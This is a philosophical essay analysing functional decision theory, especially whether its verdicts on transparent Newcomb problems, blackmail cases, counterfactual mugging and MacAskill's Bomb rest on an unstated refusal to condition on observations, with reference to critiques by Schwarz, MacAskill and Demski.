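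Reading B also works only if the predictor is fallible. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who sets N to "two-box" can't condition on a full box, because a full box is then impossible. EDT has a similar problem with acts the agent assigns probability zero.

Reading C requires one more number, the probability r that Fiona gave, before she saw anything, to one-boxing on a full box. An accurate predictor fills the box for a one-boxer and an inaccurate predictor fills it for a two-boxer. Once she sees the money, her probability that this prediction was accurate is

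s = 0.99r / (0.99r + 0.01(1 − r))

She now sets N to each choice in turn and recomputes the contents of the box, using s in place of A's 99%. One-boxing wins once s is a little over one half, which happens when r is just above 1%. If she thought the two choices equally likely, s is 99% and she gets A's figures. If she gave one-boxing one chance in a thousand, s is about 9% and two-boxing looks far better. Her reasoning in that case is strange but valid, because she expected to two-box, so the money suggests that the predictor made a mistake, and a mistaken predictor would have left the box empty for a one-boxer.

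An agent who expects to one-box on a full box does so, and an agent who is all but certain that she will two-box does that, so each expectation confirms itself. The formula for C does not specify which expectation she starts with. Yudkowsky and Soares criticize EDT for a similar fault. They say that Eve, who follows EDT, is "at the mercy of her priors" in a way that Carl and Fiona are not. Under reading C, Fiona would also be at the mercy of her priors, but only if she started with an extreme opinion about what she would do.

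Parfit's hitchhiker follows the same pattern. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if she will pay him $1,000 once they arrive. Being left behind would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000. Here x is finding herself safely in the city, when she no longer needs the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem precisely equivalent to the transparent boxes, and the payoffs match after subtracting a constant, provided the agent facing the boxes always takes both when B is empty. Subtracting $1,001,000 from each of her possible winnings leaves −$1,000 for one-boxing on a full box (paying the driver), $0 for two-boxing on a full box (not paying), and −$1,000,000 for finding it empty (being left in the desert).

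All three verdicts therefore carry over. On reading A she pays. On reading B she keeps her money if she reaches the city, which she rarely does. On reading C she pays unless she was about 99% sure beforehand that she wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares give only the first verdict and do not apply equation (4) to the case.

### The termite letter

Yudkowsky and Soares call the termite problem the XOR blackmail, after "exclusive or", because exactly one of two statements is true whenever the letter comes: the house is sound and the agent will pay the $1,000, or it is infested and she will not. In the simplest version, the predictor is never wrong.

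Let t be her probability of termites before any letter comes. On reading A she compares two ways of living under the predictor's rule:

Pay: she loses $1,000,000 with probability t and $1,000 with probability 1 − t

Refuse: she loses $1,000,000 with probability t and nothing otherwise

Refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − t). If t is one half, being willing to pay costs her $500 on average and doesn't make termites any less likely.

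*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) reaches the same verdict by a slightly different route. Its FDT agent notes that paying might change whether she gets the letter but could not change whether she has termites. She then calculates that if she has termites and pays, she loses $1,001,000. That loss can't happen under the predictor's rule, because someone who would pay gets no letter if her house has termites. The figure comes from the paper's expected utility formula, which scores an act as though she performed it in every state, and so includes the $1,000 payment even where no letter would arrive. The conclusion survives the correction, because refusing costs the same as paying if there are termites and $1,000 less if there are not.

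Under reading B, Fiona sets N to "pay" and then conditions on having the letter. A payer gets the letter only if her house has no termites, so she expects to lose $1,000. Fiona then sets N to "refuse" and conditions on the letter again. A refuser gets it only if her house has termites, so she expects to lose $1,000,000. Fiona therefore pays, as Eve does.

The letter depends on both her decision and the state of her house. The two are unrelated until she conditions on the letter, and then either one reveals the other, because she knows that exactly one of the letter's two statements is true. Intervening on her decision is supposed to stop her from treating her choice as news about the termites, but it doesn't here, because she conditions on the letter only after intervening.

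B also resembles EDT for a more general reason. In Fiona's graphs for these problems, the decision node has no causes, and setting a variable with no causes is mathematically the same as conditioning on its value. B's formula therefore equals E(V | N = a, OBS = x), which is equation (2) with the decision node in place of the physical act. The two formulas agree if the act always matches the node's output for x. In the paper's nine dilemmas, B differs from EDT only in the smoking lesion and cosmic ray problems, where the act can provide evidence that the node does not.

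Under reading C, Fiona first updates on the letter, which moves her probability of termites from t to τ, a value that depends on how likely she thought she was to pay. She then sets N and recomputes whether the letter comes. The termites do not depend on N, so τ is the same for both choices, and refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − τ). She therefore refuses if τ is below 1. If she was already certain that she would refuse, the letter implies that she has termites, so τ = 1. The two choices then tie, because a payer with termites would not have received the letter and would have paid nothing. In that case, her only reason to refuse under C is that refusing is never worse.

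MacDermott and colleagues define an updateful version of FDT with a formula that intervenes on the decision and conditions on the observation. Their updateful agent two-boxes when the boxes are transparent, which matches B. They also say, without giving a calculation, that she and an EDT agent "intuitively disagree" about XOR blackmail, but an agent who follows B pays, as EDT recommends. Under reading C, the updateful agent would refuse to pay, but she would also one-box on a full transparent box unless she had been almost certain that she wouldn't.

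Both of their verdicts follow if the agent conditions on what she has seen and holds it fixed while varying her decision. If the box is fixed as full, two-boxing gains her $1,000. If the letter is fixed and her opinion about the termites is already settled, paying only loses her $1,000. Updating this way removes part of what FDT adds to CDT, because a predictor's forecast no longer varies with her choice once she has seen the result. Such updating would explain MacDermott and colleagues' remark, but their formula does not express it under the ordinary rules for do.

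### A blackmailer who sometimes errs

In the mechanical blackmail problem, Fiona gets a letter only if the blackmailer expects her to pay $1,000 to stop a program that would cost her $1,000,000. Suppose the blackmailer predicts perfectly. Under reading A, Fiona compares losing $1,000 with never receiving a letter, and refuses. Reading B gives no answer, because she can't condition on a letter that refusing makes impossible. Under reading C, she first infers from the letter that she was going to pay. She then sets N to "refuse", which gives a scenario where no letter is sent, and she refuses.

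Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose the blackmailer has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay and makes no other errors. On reading A, paying costs Fiona $1,000 for certain and refusing costs her $900 on average (0.0009 × $1,000,000), so she refuses.

They add that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. By their own method she would refuse, because refusing at that rate costs $110 on average, even less than before. The two options break even at an error rate of 0.1%, where the rate times $1,000,000 equals $1,000. They almost certainly meant 0.11%, a probability of 0.0011, at which refusing costs $1,100 on average. That is as far above the break-even rate as their 0.0009 is below it.

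On reading B, the agent pays at any error rate above zero, because once she conditions on the letter, she loses $1,000,000 if she refuses and $1,000 if she pays. The blackmailer can foresee this and will send her letters.

Reading C runs into worse trouble. Let r now be Fiona's prior probability that she would pay on receiving a letter. Payers always get one, and refusers get one only by mistake. When a letter arrives, her probability that the blackmailer is making that mistake rises from 0.0009 to

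0.0009 / (r + 0.0009(1 − r))

If she was sure that she would pay, she learns nothing from the letter and the figure stays at 0.0009. She sets N to "refuse", imagines that the letter would probably not have come, expects to lose $900, and refuses. If she was sure that she would refuse, the letter proves that the blackmailer has erred, so it would have come whatever she chose. Refusing would then cost her $1,000,000, so she pays. In both cases she does the opposite of what she was sure she would do.

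She is indifferent when r is about 90%, pays when it is lower, and refuses when it is higher. Yudkowsky and Soares use this kind of instability as an argument against CDT. In the Death in Damascus problem, Carl wants to flee if he expects to stay and wants to stay if he expects to flee. They describe a procedure by the philosopher James Joyce under which Carl's probabilities settle where he is indifferent, at 50.05% for staying and 49.95% for fleeing. The same procedure would leave an agent who follows C about 90% confident that she will pay the blackmailer, and indifferent between paying and refusing.

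The erring blackmailer is therefore the paper's best case for distinguishing A from C. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fiona refuses even though she knows the blackmailer predicted wrongly. An agent who had updated on that knowledge and carried it into her hypotheticals would pay. But in the transparent Newcomb problem and XOR blackmail, an agent who follows C gives the paper's answer as long as she starts with moderate expectations about herself, so those two verdicts do not show that the theory is updateless.

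### Counterfactual mugging

Yudkowsky and Soares never discuss counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks for $100 because a fair coin landed tails, and would have given $10,000 on heads to anyone it expected to pay on tails. Let x be "tails", so that N is the node for what the agent does on hearing it, and let Omega's predictions always be right. On reading A, setting N to "pay" gives her $10,000 on heads and costs her $100 on tails:

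0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Setting N to "refuse" gives her nothing on either side of the coin. She pays.

On reading B, she rules out heads. Paying then costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so she refuses. She also refuses on reading C, because she updates on tails and the coin doesn't depend on her decision, so it stays tails whatever the value of N. B and C always agree when the observation is not downstream of the decision node, as they do for a CDT agent.

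In the paper's four sensitive dilemmas, the agent's choice changes her chance of seeing what she saw. A two-boxer rarely sees a full box, and someone known to refuse blackmail rarely gets a blackmail letter. In counterfactual mugging, the chance of tails is one half whatever she does. Her choice instead affects what happens on heads, which appears in the last term of the split sum. An agent who follows C can imagine that the box would have been empty or that the letter would never have come, so she shares many of A's verdicts in the paper. But she cannot imagine that the coin would have landed heads, so she never counts the $10,000.

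These verdicts are for an agent who treats "tails" as an observation. If she had put the result of the toss into P, she would keep her money on all three readings, as she would under equation (4).

### Dilemmas in which the reading makes no difference

In the paper's other dilemmas, the agent sees nothing informative between the start of the problem and her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares omit x from their notation for these dilemmas, and without x the three formulas are the same.

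The twin prisoner's dilemma is the plainest example of a problem where the verdict stays the same. An agent and her exact psychological twin choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Fiona, the FDT agent, sets the output of the function that both twins compute, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues point out that updatelessness can't affect the choice in the twin version of any game where each player makes a single decision that does not depend on an observation. In their classification, the updateful and updateless forms of FDT both cooperate with a twin, and both one-box in Newcomb's problem when box B is opaque.

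Fiona does see something in the opaque version, namely the $1,000 in box A. But it is there whatever the predictor forecast, so conditioning on it changes nothing. (The paper prints $999,000 for the value of Eve's one-boxing, although its 99% chance of a full box gives $990,000. This is another slip in its arithmetic, and a harmless one.)

In the smoking lesion, the agent could learn whether she has the lesion if she could observe her own preferences. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000, people without it mildly dislike smoking, and the agent, Fiona, can't tell which preferences she has. If p is the probability of the lesion, smoking is better than refraining by p × $1,000, because the node she sets determines her act only if she has the lesion. If she could observe her preferences, she would learn that she had the lesion, and if she conditioned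 on that, she would find smoking better by the full $1,000. Conditioning would change the margin, but she would smoke either way.

In the cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a vanishingly small chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she decides, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If Eve's model assigns a very high probability to her taking the $1, then taking the $100 would be evidence of a ray, so she takes the $1. Fiona sets the output of her decision function, which the ray does not affect, and takes the $100. She learns about the ray only afterwards, if at all, so she has no observation to condition on when she chooses.

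In Death in Damascus, Fiona meets Death before she chooses, and the paper puts this encounter into P. Moving it into x would not change her choice, because Death delivers the same message whichever city he has predicted. Whether or not she conditions on the message, Fiona expects him to be wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the $1,000 that fleeing would cost. The decision problem leaves out a detail from the old tale behind it, in which Death looks surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment is in Aleppo. An agent who saw and understood that look would have observed the result of a prediction, which would make the case a transparent one.

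Soares and Levinstein add a variant in which the agent may also climb Mount Olympus. She values escaping Death at $1,000. The climb costs $1,001, but if she dies there she can talk with the gods, which she values at $1,501, for a net gain of $500. A CDT agent sees the climb as worse than both other options wherever Death may be, so he goes to Damascus or Aleppo and gets nothing. Fiona climbs and gets $500. She again hears the same message in every case, so the three readings agree. They also agree on the paper's closing example, in which ten agents each win $1,000,000 if all ten pay $1,000 to vote. FDT agents who know that they reason alike all vote. The case for preferring FDT to CDT in these problems rests on subjunctive dependence, which an updateful FDT agent could also take into account.

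If an FDT agent conditions on what it sees, FDT does not do better than both CDT and EDT in any of the nine dilemmas. In the five where conditioning makes no difference, FDT agrees with either CDT or EDT. An updateless FDT agent differs from both only in Parfit's hitchhiker, the transparent Newcomb problem and the mechanical blackmail, and in all three an FDT agent that conditions makes the same choice as CDT and EDT agents. The conditioning version would still do better than CDT on some problems and better than EDT on others. It would also be a distinct theory, since neither rival matches it in all nine dilemmas.

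In the table, the verdicts for CDT, EDT and reading A come from Yudkowsky and Soares, with two exceptions. EDT's verdict in Death in Damascus comes from Soares and Levinstein, and the bottom row comes from the calculations above, as do the verdicts for B and C.

| Dilemma | A: intervene, never condition | B: intervene, then condition | C: condition, then intervene | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
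| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Newcomb, opaque box | One-box | One-box | One-box | Two-box | One-box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Refrain |
| Cosmic ray | Take $100 | Take $100 | Take $100 | Take $100 | Take $1, if she expects to |
| Death in Damascus | Stay | Stay | Stay | No stable answer | Stay |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay | Refuse | Pay, if her prior chance of paying exceeds about 1% | Refuse | Refuse |
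| Transparent Newcomb | One-box | Two-box | One-box, if her prior chance of it exceeds about 1% | Two-box | Two-box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Mechanical blackmail, 0.09% error | Refuse | Pay | No stable answer | Pay | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

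## Do the verdicts on transparent cases rest on an unstated assumption?

An agent can accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about calculators and predictors and still take both boxes when she sees the million, if she first supposes that her decision function gives a certain output and then conditions on the full box. The verdicts that set FDT apart from both CDT and EDT therefore require her to take subjunctive dependence into account and not to hold fixed what she has seen while she compares her options.

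The objection to the 2017 paper is that it highlights subjunctive dependence but also relies on a refusal to condition on observations, which it doesn't defend separately. The example of the two calculators gives a reader some reason to let a forecast vary with her choice, but no reason to let the contents of a box vary while she is looking at them. Conditioning is the standard way to use evidence, so anyone who tells an agent to choose without it should give an argument for doing so.

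The gap is easier to see in Yudkowsky and Soares's diagnosis of the rival theories, that "EDT's hypotheticals respect too many correlations between variables; CDT's hypotheticals respect too few." This explains why an EDT agent refrains from smoking in the lesion problem and why a CDT agent takes both boxes when box B is opaque, but not why an EDT agent takes both boxes when they are transparent. She respects the correlation between her choice and the forecast, and she would leave the $1,000 behind if she couldn't see into box B. But once she has conditioned on the million being in box B, the correlation no longer makes a difference to her. If she goes wrong, it is by conditioning, which the diagnosis leaves out.

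The philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill have both criticized the paper at length, but neither makes the charge in quite this form or uses the word "updateless". The plainest statement that something is missing comes from a defender, a MIRI employee who posts as Vaniver. In a comment under MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), Vaniver says that FDT jumps from considering only what lies downstream of the agent to considering everything, that this jump "does need justification", and that the existing case for it is less compelling than it should be. Vaniver also recalls that the jump's old name, "updatelessness", was confusing at first because it sounded like advice to take no input from one's environment.

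### What does the agent suppose?

In 2018 Schwarz published an edited version of his referee report on the paper. In his account of the transparent boxes, you know that the million is there because you can see it, but "according to FDT, this is irrelevant", and the choice depends instead on what the box would contain on different assumptions about what FDT recommends. This is right about how Fiona, the FDT agent, scores her options, but she still uses what she sees to pick her decision node.

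Schwarz objects in the same way to FDT's verdict on blackmail. In his version, a single payment of $1 saves you from ruin by a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting you but not infallible. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. A commenter later pointed out that an FDT agent would pay if the blackmailer erred often enough, and Schwarz agreed that the verdict depends on the error rate. If ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing is right under equation (4) only when the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million.

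Schwarz's complaint most relevant to the charge is about what the agent supposes when she weighs an option. He says that much of the paper has her suppose that she performs an act, while other passages have her suppose that FDT gives a certain output for a certain input. On the act version, FDT would be a special case of CDT as several of CDT's founders conceived it, since they too ask what would happen if the agent performed the act. The act version would also require strange claims about ordinary English. Suppose the right-hand box is empty. Schwarz says that if you took it alone, you would get an empty box, but on the act version you would have to say that you'd find a million in it.

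Schwarz's example doesn't match the transparent problem as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, because their predictor's decision depends only on what the agent would do on seeing a full box. But they do make a claim of this kind about the opaque problem. They imagine Carl, the CDT agent, walking away from a perfect predictor with $1,000, and say that if he had taken one box, box B would have been full. Schwarz allows that when the predictor is highly reliable, such sentences can be true on a "backtracking" reading, which he credits to the philosopher Terry Horgan. The ordinary reading is still possible, and it is more natural if the predictor is less reliable.

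An agent can leave $1,000 beside a full box only if there is a full box, so when she supposes that act she also supposes the observation. When she supposes that her function returns "one-box" for the input "full", she supposes nothing about whether that input ever occurs. By moving from acts to outputs, Yudkowsky and Soares make it possible to leave out the observation, but not necessary, since she could still condition on the full box afterwards. Because the paper talks in terms of acts, a reader could easily miss where the observation is dropped.

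Schwarz also notices the result, objecting that FDT sometimes requires an agent to assess an act "by looking exclusively at scenarios in which that act is not performed". If a perfect blackmailer foresees that Fiona would refuse, he never writes to her, so the scenario by which she judges refusing contains no refusal. "Exclusively" is right only for a perfect predictor. If the blackmailer errs 0.09% of the time, Fiona refuses a letter in 0.09% of the scenarios. The objection would not apply to an agent who intervened and then conditioned on the letter, because she would consider only scenarios with a letter. It does apply to an agent who first updates on the letter and then lets the letter vary with her choice. Schwarz is therefore objecting to letting an observation vary at all. Full updatelessness also brings back possibilities that don't depend on the choice, which goes further than anything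 he discusses.

Schwarz finds a drawback here that *Functional Decision Theory* does not acknowledge. The paper says that FDT meets the constraints of a representation theorem by James Joyce, which proves that anyone whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms will maximize expected utility. Schwarz points out that, in Joyce's theorem, an act is true on the supposition of that act, whereas in the blackmail case refusing is plausibly false on the supposition that FDT recommends refusing. If he is right, Joyce's theorem as it stands does not apply to FDT, partly because of how FDT treats observations. He also gives a reason that concerns only subjunctive dependence, which is that an agent who supposes something mathematically false may no longer have coherent probabilities.

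### MacAskill's Bomb

MacAskill describes FDT as a theory that counts some non-causal correlations in addition to those CDT already counts, and says that otherwise "FDT behaves in the same way as CDT." He writes P(S † A) for the probability of a state S if the agent's algorithm gave the output A, with no separate symbol for what the agent has seen. Although he read the paper closely enough to quote it a dozen times, his summary includes only one of the two differences from CDT that the paper lists.

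His main counterexample, Bomb, is a transparent case. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put a bomb in Left if he expected you to take Right. Otherwise he put nothing in Left. He errs once in a trillion trillion cases. He left a note saying that he predicted you would take Right, so he put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict you again.

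According to MacAskill, CDT and EDT recommend Right, while FDT recommends Left because if the agent's algorithm output "Left", it would also have done so in the simulation, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. He gives no calculation, but equation (4) supplies one. An agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb sees one only when the predictor errs, so she burns with a probability of 1 in 10²⁴. An agent who would take Right pays $100 almost every time. Left is therefore better unless she counts burning to death as worse than losing about $10²⁶. Yudkowsky and Soares set the cost of dying at $1,000,000 in the hitchhiker problem, and at that price the risk costs her $10⁻¹⁸ on average.

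Bomb has the same structure as the problem of the blackmailer who sometimes errs. Taking Right corresponds to paying, and the bomb corresponds to the letter, which goes to those who pay and, by mistake, to a few who don't. Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted the matching verdict in print. Their agent refuses to pay even when she holds the letter and knows that the blackmailer misjudged her. MacAskill's example adds a more vivid loss. One commenter under his post thinks it is too vivid, because people handle tiny chances of terrible outcomes badly. Many would also refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried the same one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of burning to death. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. That is a fairer test of intuition, but the agent would still be choosing to lose $1,000 when she could lose $100.

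The verdict also depends on what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill does not specify. Another commenter notes that if the simulated agent saw no bomb, an agent who does see one should take Right even according to UDT. In equation (4), the forecast would then depend on the node for an empty Left box, while the agent facing the bomb would be varying a different node, which has no influence on the forecast. She would pay the $100 for the same reason that Fiona takes both boxes when box B is empty. Equation (4) recommends Left only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

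MacAskill uses Bomb to show that FDT agents violate a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, a decision-maker who is certain of the state of nature and of what each action would give her should choose the action with the highest utility. He considers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. He replies that a proposition has probability 1 for an agent once it is part of her evidence, and that one could write similar principles for near-certainty.

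MacAskill comes closest to discussing observations in this principle, which assumes that the agent conditions on them. By "certainty" he means certainty after the agent has seen the bomb. Fiona would share that certainty as a belief, but she would still score her options using probabilities that include the cases without a bomb. Abram Demski, a decision theorist who replied to MacAskill at length, would reject this version of the principle, but says that an FDT agent could accept one that referred to her uncertainty before the observation. Other commenters say that paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker also violates the principle, because once the agent reaches the city she knows exactly what she will lose by paying. The principle therefore counts against a verdict that the theory's supporters regard as a success, which gives readers a reason to doubt whichever of the two they are less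 sure of.

Guaranteed Payoffs does not conflict with subjunctive dependence itself. The principle does not apply to an agent facing an opaque box, because she is uncertain about its contents. MacAskill concludes that FDT "in any form" will violate the principle, but an FDT agent who conditions on her observations after intervening takes Right in Bomb, while still one-boxing when the box is opaque and cooperating with her twin. His objection applies to the treatment of observations. Using subjunctive dependence to defend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, as *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) does before discussing Bomb, is not enough to answer it.

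### Does the paper defend the refusal to condition?

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they did not hide the assumption. Beside equation (4) they name two differences from CDT, one of which is that an FDT agent does not condition on her observations. But they don't defend this difference there, and what defence they offer comes earlier, in their discussion of the transparent boxes.

They begin by noting that many people think the hitchhiker should pay the driver but the agent in front of the transparent boxes should take both, although the two problems have the same structure. They suggest that the framing is responsible, since one story makes the money vivid, while the other makes dying in the desert vivid and adds a moral debt to a rescuer. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust.

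A commenter on Schwarz's post reframed the problem in the other direction, and Schwarz restated the example. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday she asks him to give back $9. She explains that she read the FDT paper on Monday and worked out that the theory would recommend returning the $9, which amused her so much that she paid him $20 instead of $10. According to FDT, Fred should return the $9 because he then ends up with $11 instead of $10, even though he has had the $20 all week. Few people would feel inclined to pay Alice. If framing discredits the intuition that one should take both boxes, it also discredits the intuition that one should pay the driver, so the paper's arguments have to settle the matter without relying on either intuition.

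Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to one-boxing if they had advance notice of the transparent boxes, and that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. This argument supports not conditioning on what one sees in the boxes, and it makes no use of subjunctive dependence. A CDT agent binds herself because doing so before the forecast causes the predictor to fill the box. If she simply went on choosing by the probabilities and causal possibilities she had at that time, she would one-box on causal grounds alone. If the notice came after the forecast, she would see no point in binding herself, so the claim about CDT agents is true only when the notice comes early enough. For an agent who hears of the problem later, the argument also needs subjunctive or evidential dependence.

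The disputed step is from the claim that an agent should bind herself to the claim that she should act as though bound. MacAskill rejects it by assessing acts separately from people. On what he calls global CDT, the right sort of person to be may be one who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, while defecting remains the right act. A commenter on his post who is sympathetic to UDT imagines an agent in front of the bomb who says that she never made a commitment, cares only about herself, and so may rationally take Right. The commenter admits to not knowing how to reply. Yudkowsky and Soares support the step by saying that a correct theory should endorse its own use. An FDT agent who conditions on what she sees also fails that test, since before she sees the boxes she would want to bind her later self. The test therefore favours not conditioning, whichever kind of dependence the agent counts.

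A recent post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), keeps the recommendations but attributes them to something like "cooperating with your past self", a consideration from outside decision theory. Anyone who accepts this agrees with the charge that the commitment is separate, but still takes Left in Bomb.

The value-of-information argument is that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off, whereas an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes. This argument too supports only the refusal to condition, because an agent who counted subjunctive dependence and conditioned on the full box would also buy the blindfold. It doesn't help against CDT in this problem, because a CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see into them, so she expects the same winnings either way and has no use for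 a blindfold. The argument's premise about information, a commonplace in economics, also assumes that nobody else reacts to what the agent knows. The predictor does react to it here, and a card player whose opponents know that she has seen their hands may likewise wish that she hadn't looked.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that information is a tool, and that an agent can disregard information she expects to be a lie. An EDT agent can also do that, because she conditions on having heard the claim, not on its truth. But in the transparent problem the agent sees the real contents of the box. To defend FDT's verdict, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to explain why she should give that true information no weight when she compares her options.

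Yudkowsky and Soares say that the argument from utility gives the other two arguments "their teeth". They write that one-boxing with transparent boxes may look strange but works, because FDT agents almost always find a million and followers of the other theories almost always find an empty box. They suggest it would be odd to hide textbooks of the correct decision theory from a beloved daughter for fear that she would do worse by adopting it. The argument does support subjunctive dependence when the opaque problem and the smoking lesion are taken together, since an agent who uses subjunctive dependence one-boxes in the first and smokes in the second. With transparent boxes, it supports not conditioning on what the agent sees, but it doesn't favour subjunctive dependence over evidential dependence, because an updateless EDT agent would collect the same million. In both places, the argument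 assumes that theories should be compared by how their followers do on average before anyone has looked in the box.

The paper comes closest to directly defending the practice of varying what one has seen when it later answers the objection that FDT agents are deluded. It says of CDT and FDT that "both hypotheticals contain impossibilities." Facing a perfect predictor, a CDT agent imagines that the predictor got her wrong, and an FDT agent imagines that she saw something else. This defence depends on the predictor being perfect. Schwarz and MacAskill both stipulate predictors who sometimes err, and against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one two-boxer in a hundred really does find a full box and take everything. A CDT agent who considers taking both boxes is then imagining an event that is rare but consistent with all she has seen.

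### Average payoff or payoff in the situation at hand?

Schwarz denies that FDT agents plainly do better. If you already hold the blackmail letter or are looking at a full box, you fare "dramatically better" by following CDT than FDT. FDT agents come out ahead only when one also counts how often each kind of agent ends up in each situation. He accepts that this is reasonable to measure, and that an engineer would want to know it if she were building an agent to get the most utility over its lifetime. He adds that the answer would depend on the environment, because somebody might set out to punish FDT agents, and that an engineer could also get an agent to refuse blackmail by making a CDT agent vengeful.

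In a January 2019 comment, he described a test he finds somewhat better, which is to compare how the theories fare over many different problems, "no matter how these problems came about". Selfish CDT agents generally win on that test. He concedes that he can't prove it is the right one.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They acknowledge that nobody has defined this class formally. Schwarz replies that different meanings of "depends" give different results. If it means evidential dependence, EDT agents will often do best. A CDT agent would call even the standard Newcomb problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on a box's contents, which she can't affect. He says the reading on which FDT agents win is tailored to FDT.

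Schwarz offers a case, Procreation, in which he thinks FDT agents do worse by any measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not procreating, he would probably not exist. He values existing even miserably, so FDT recommends procreating. Commenters objected that the father can't have faced the same choice, because the story would then need an endless line of such fathers. Schwarz replied that he had specified only that the man has reason to believe it. Whoever is right, this is another transparent case, because the man knows that he exists. The verdict follows only if he lets that fact vary with his decision. If he held it fixed, he would have no reason to make himself miserable.

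MacAskill notes that the authors describe success in several ways, including the utility that agents achieve, averages over repeated dilemmas, expected utility from an unspecified standpoint, and results in possible worlds other than the agent's own. He thinks they are mostly asking which procedure would be best for an agent to run. If so, FDT does not compete with CDT and EDT, which assess acts. The best procedure would also depend on the facts. For example, he would not want his daughter to follow FDT in a world where people burned FDT agents at the stake.

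Demski supplies the standpoint that MacAskill could not find. He says FDT should do well in expected utility according to the prior for the decision problem, meaning the probabilities that describe it before the agent makes her observation. MacAskill replies that he finds it striking that this criterion "isn't mentioned in the paper", and no critic comes closer to charging FDT with an unstated assumption. He is right that the paper never states it as a criterion, though Fiona's calculations follow it. Demski concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares "dropped the ball" by not giving a simple setting that made the standard exact.

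MacAskill also thinks the criterion gives absurd advice. Suppose your prior says that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you taste both and find that you prefer hummus. He says that the prior still tells you to choose avocado, and he believes that FDT as published would agree. He is mistaken about equation (4). The agent varies only the node for someone who has tasted both and preferred hummus. Her choice at that node affects only cases where she has had that experience, and in those cases hummus is better. Demski gives the same answer in terms of policies. MacAskill is a careful reader, and his belief that FDT ignores ordinary evidence suggests that the paper does not clearly explain how an agent can use an observation without conditioning on it.

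The dispute over Bomb is about whether the history of a situation matters to a choice made in it. Demski compares the critic to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then complains that the bet was irrational. He holds that a decision problem should include how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do under that whole arrangement. If MacAskill had described only a box with a bomb and a box that costs $100, CDT and EDT agents would see no difference from Bomb, but an FDT agent would see an entirely different problem and take Right. Schwarz, by contrast, holds that how an agent came to be in a situation is generally irrelevant to which choice is right.

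The gambler comparison is weaker than it looks. Everyone agrees that the gambler should have taken the bet, but he chose before the dice fell, and the agent in front of the bomb is still choosing. Under Demski's standard, she should stick with the choice that was best before the result came in. That commitment is what is in dispute, and the standard gives her no further reason to keep it. MacAskill also notes that she is the last person alive, which removes another source of support. Nobody else will collect the average winnings, so the average is taken only over ways things might have gone.

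### The reply that you may be the prediction

In May 2020 a reader told Schwarz about a reply by the LessWrong member dxu. Schwarz had objected that you *are* being blackmailed, so it doesn't help to say that you would otherwise have avoided it. According to dxu, Schwarz assumes that the "you" in the story is the real you, when it might be a hypothetical version of you that the blackmailer is considering. On dxu's account, your decision settles which you are. If you pay, you are almost certainly real, and if you refuse, you are very likely in a scenario that never happened.

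Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he saw what dxu probably meant, but he did not agree that it was relevant to rational choice and found no argument for its relevance in the comment.

If dxu's reply worked, it would change the charge, because an agent could then condition on everything she saw and still refuse to pay. Seeing the letter would not tell her that she was the person who would suffer for refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to the same idea when Fiona, at the full box, reasons that the procedure she is running is one the predictor is predicting, "and (maybe) implemented by my body". But elsewhere they have her refuse even when she knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly, and so knows that she is real.

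Bomb shows how much the reply can establish without updatelessness. Suppose the simulated agent also sees a bomb, and the agent considers herself equally likely to be any instance of herself that sees one. She cares only about what happens to the real one. If she expects to take Right, she expects one simulation and, almost always, one real person to see a bomb, so she gives each possibility a probability of one half. Taking Left would then mean an even chance of burning to death and an even chance of saving $100, so she takes Right. If she expects to take Left, she expects the simulation always to see a bomb and the real person to see one only once in a trillion trillion cases. She is then all but certain that she is the simulation, so she takes Left. Expecting either choice leads her to make it, so uncertainty about who she is does not show that Left is correct.

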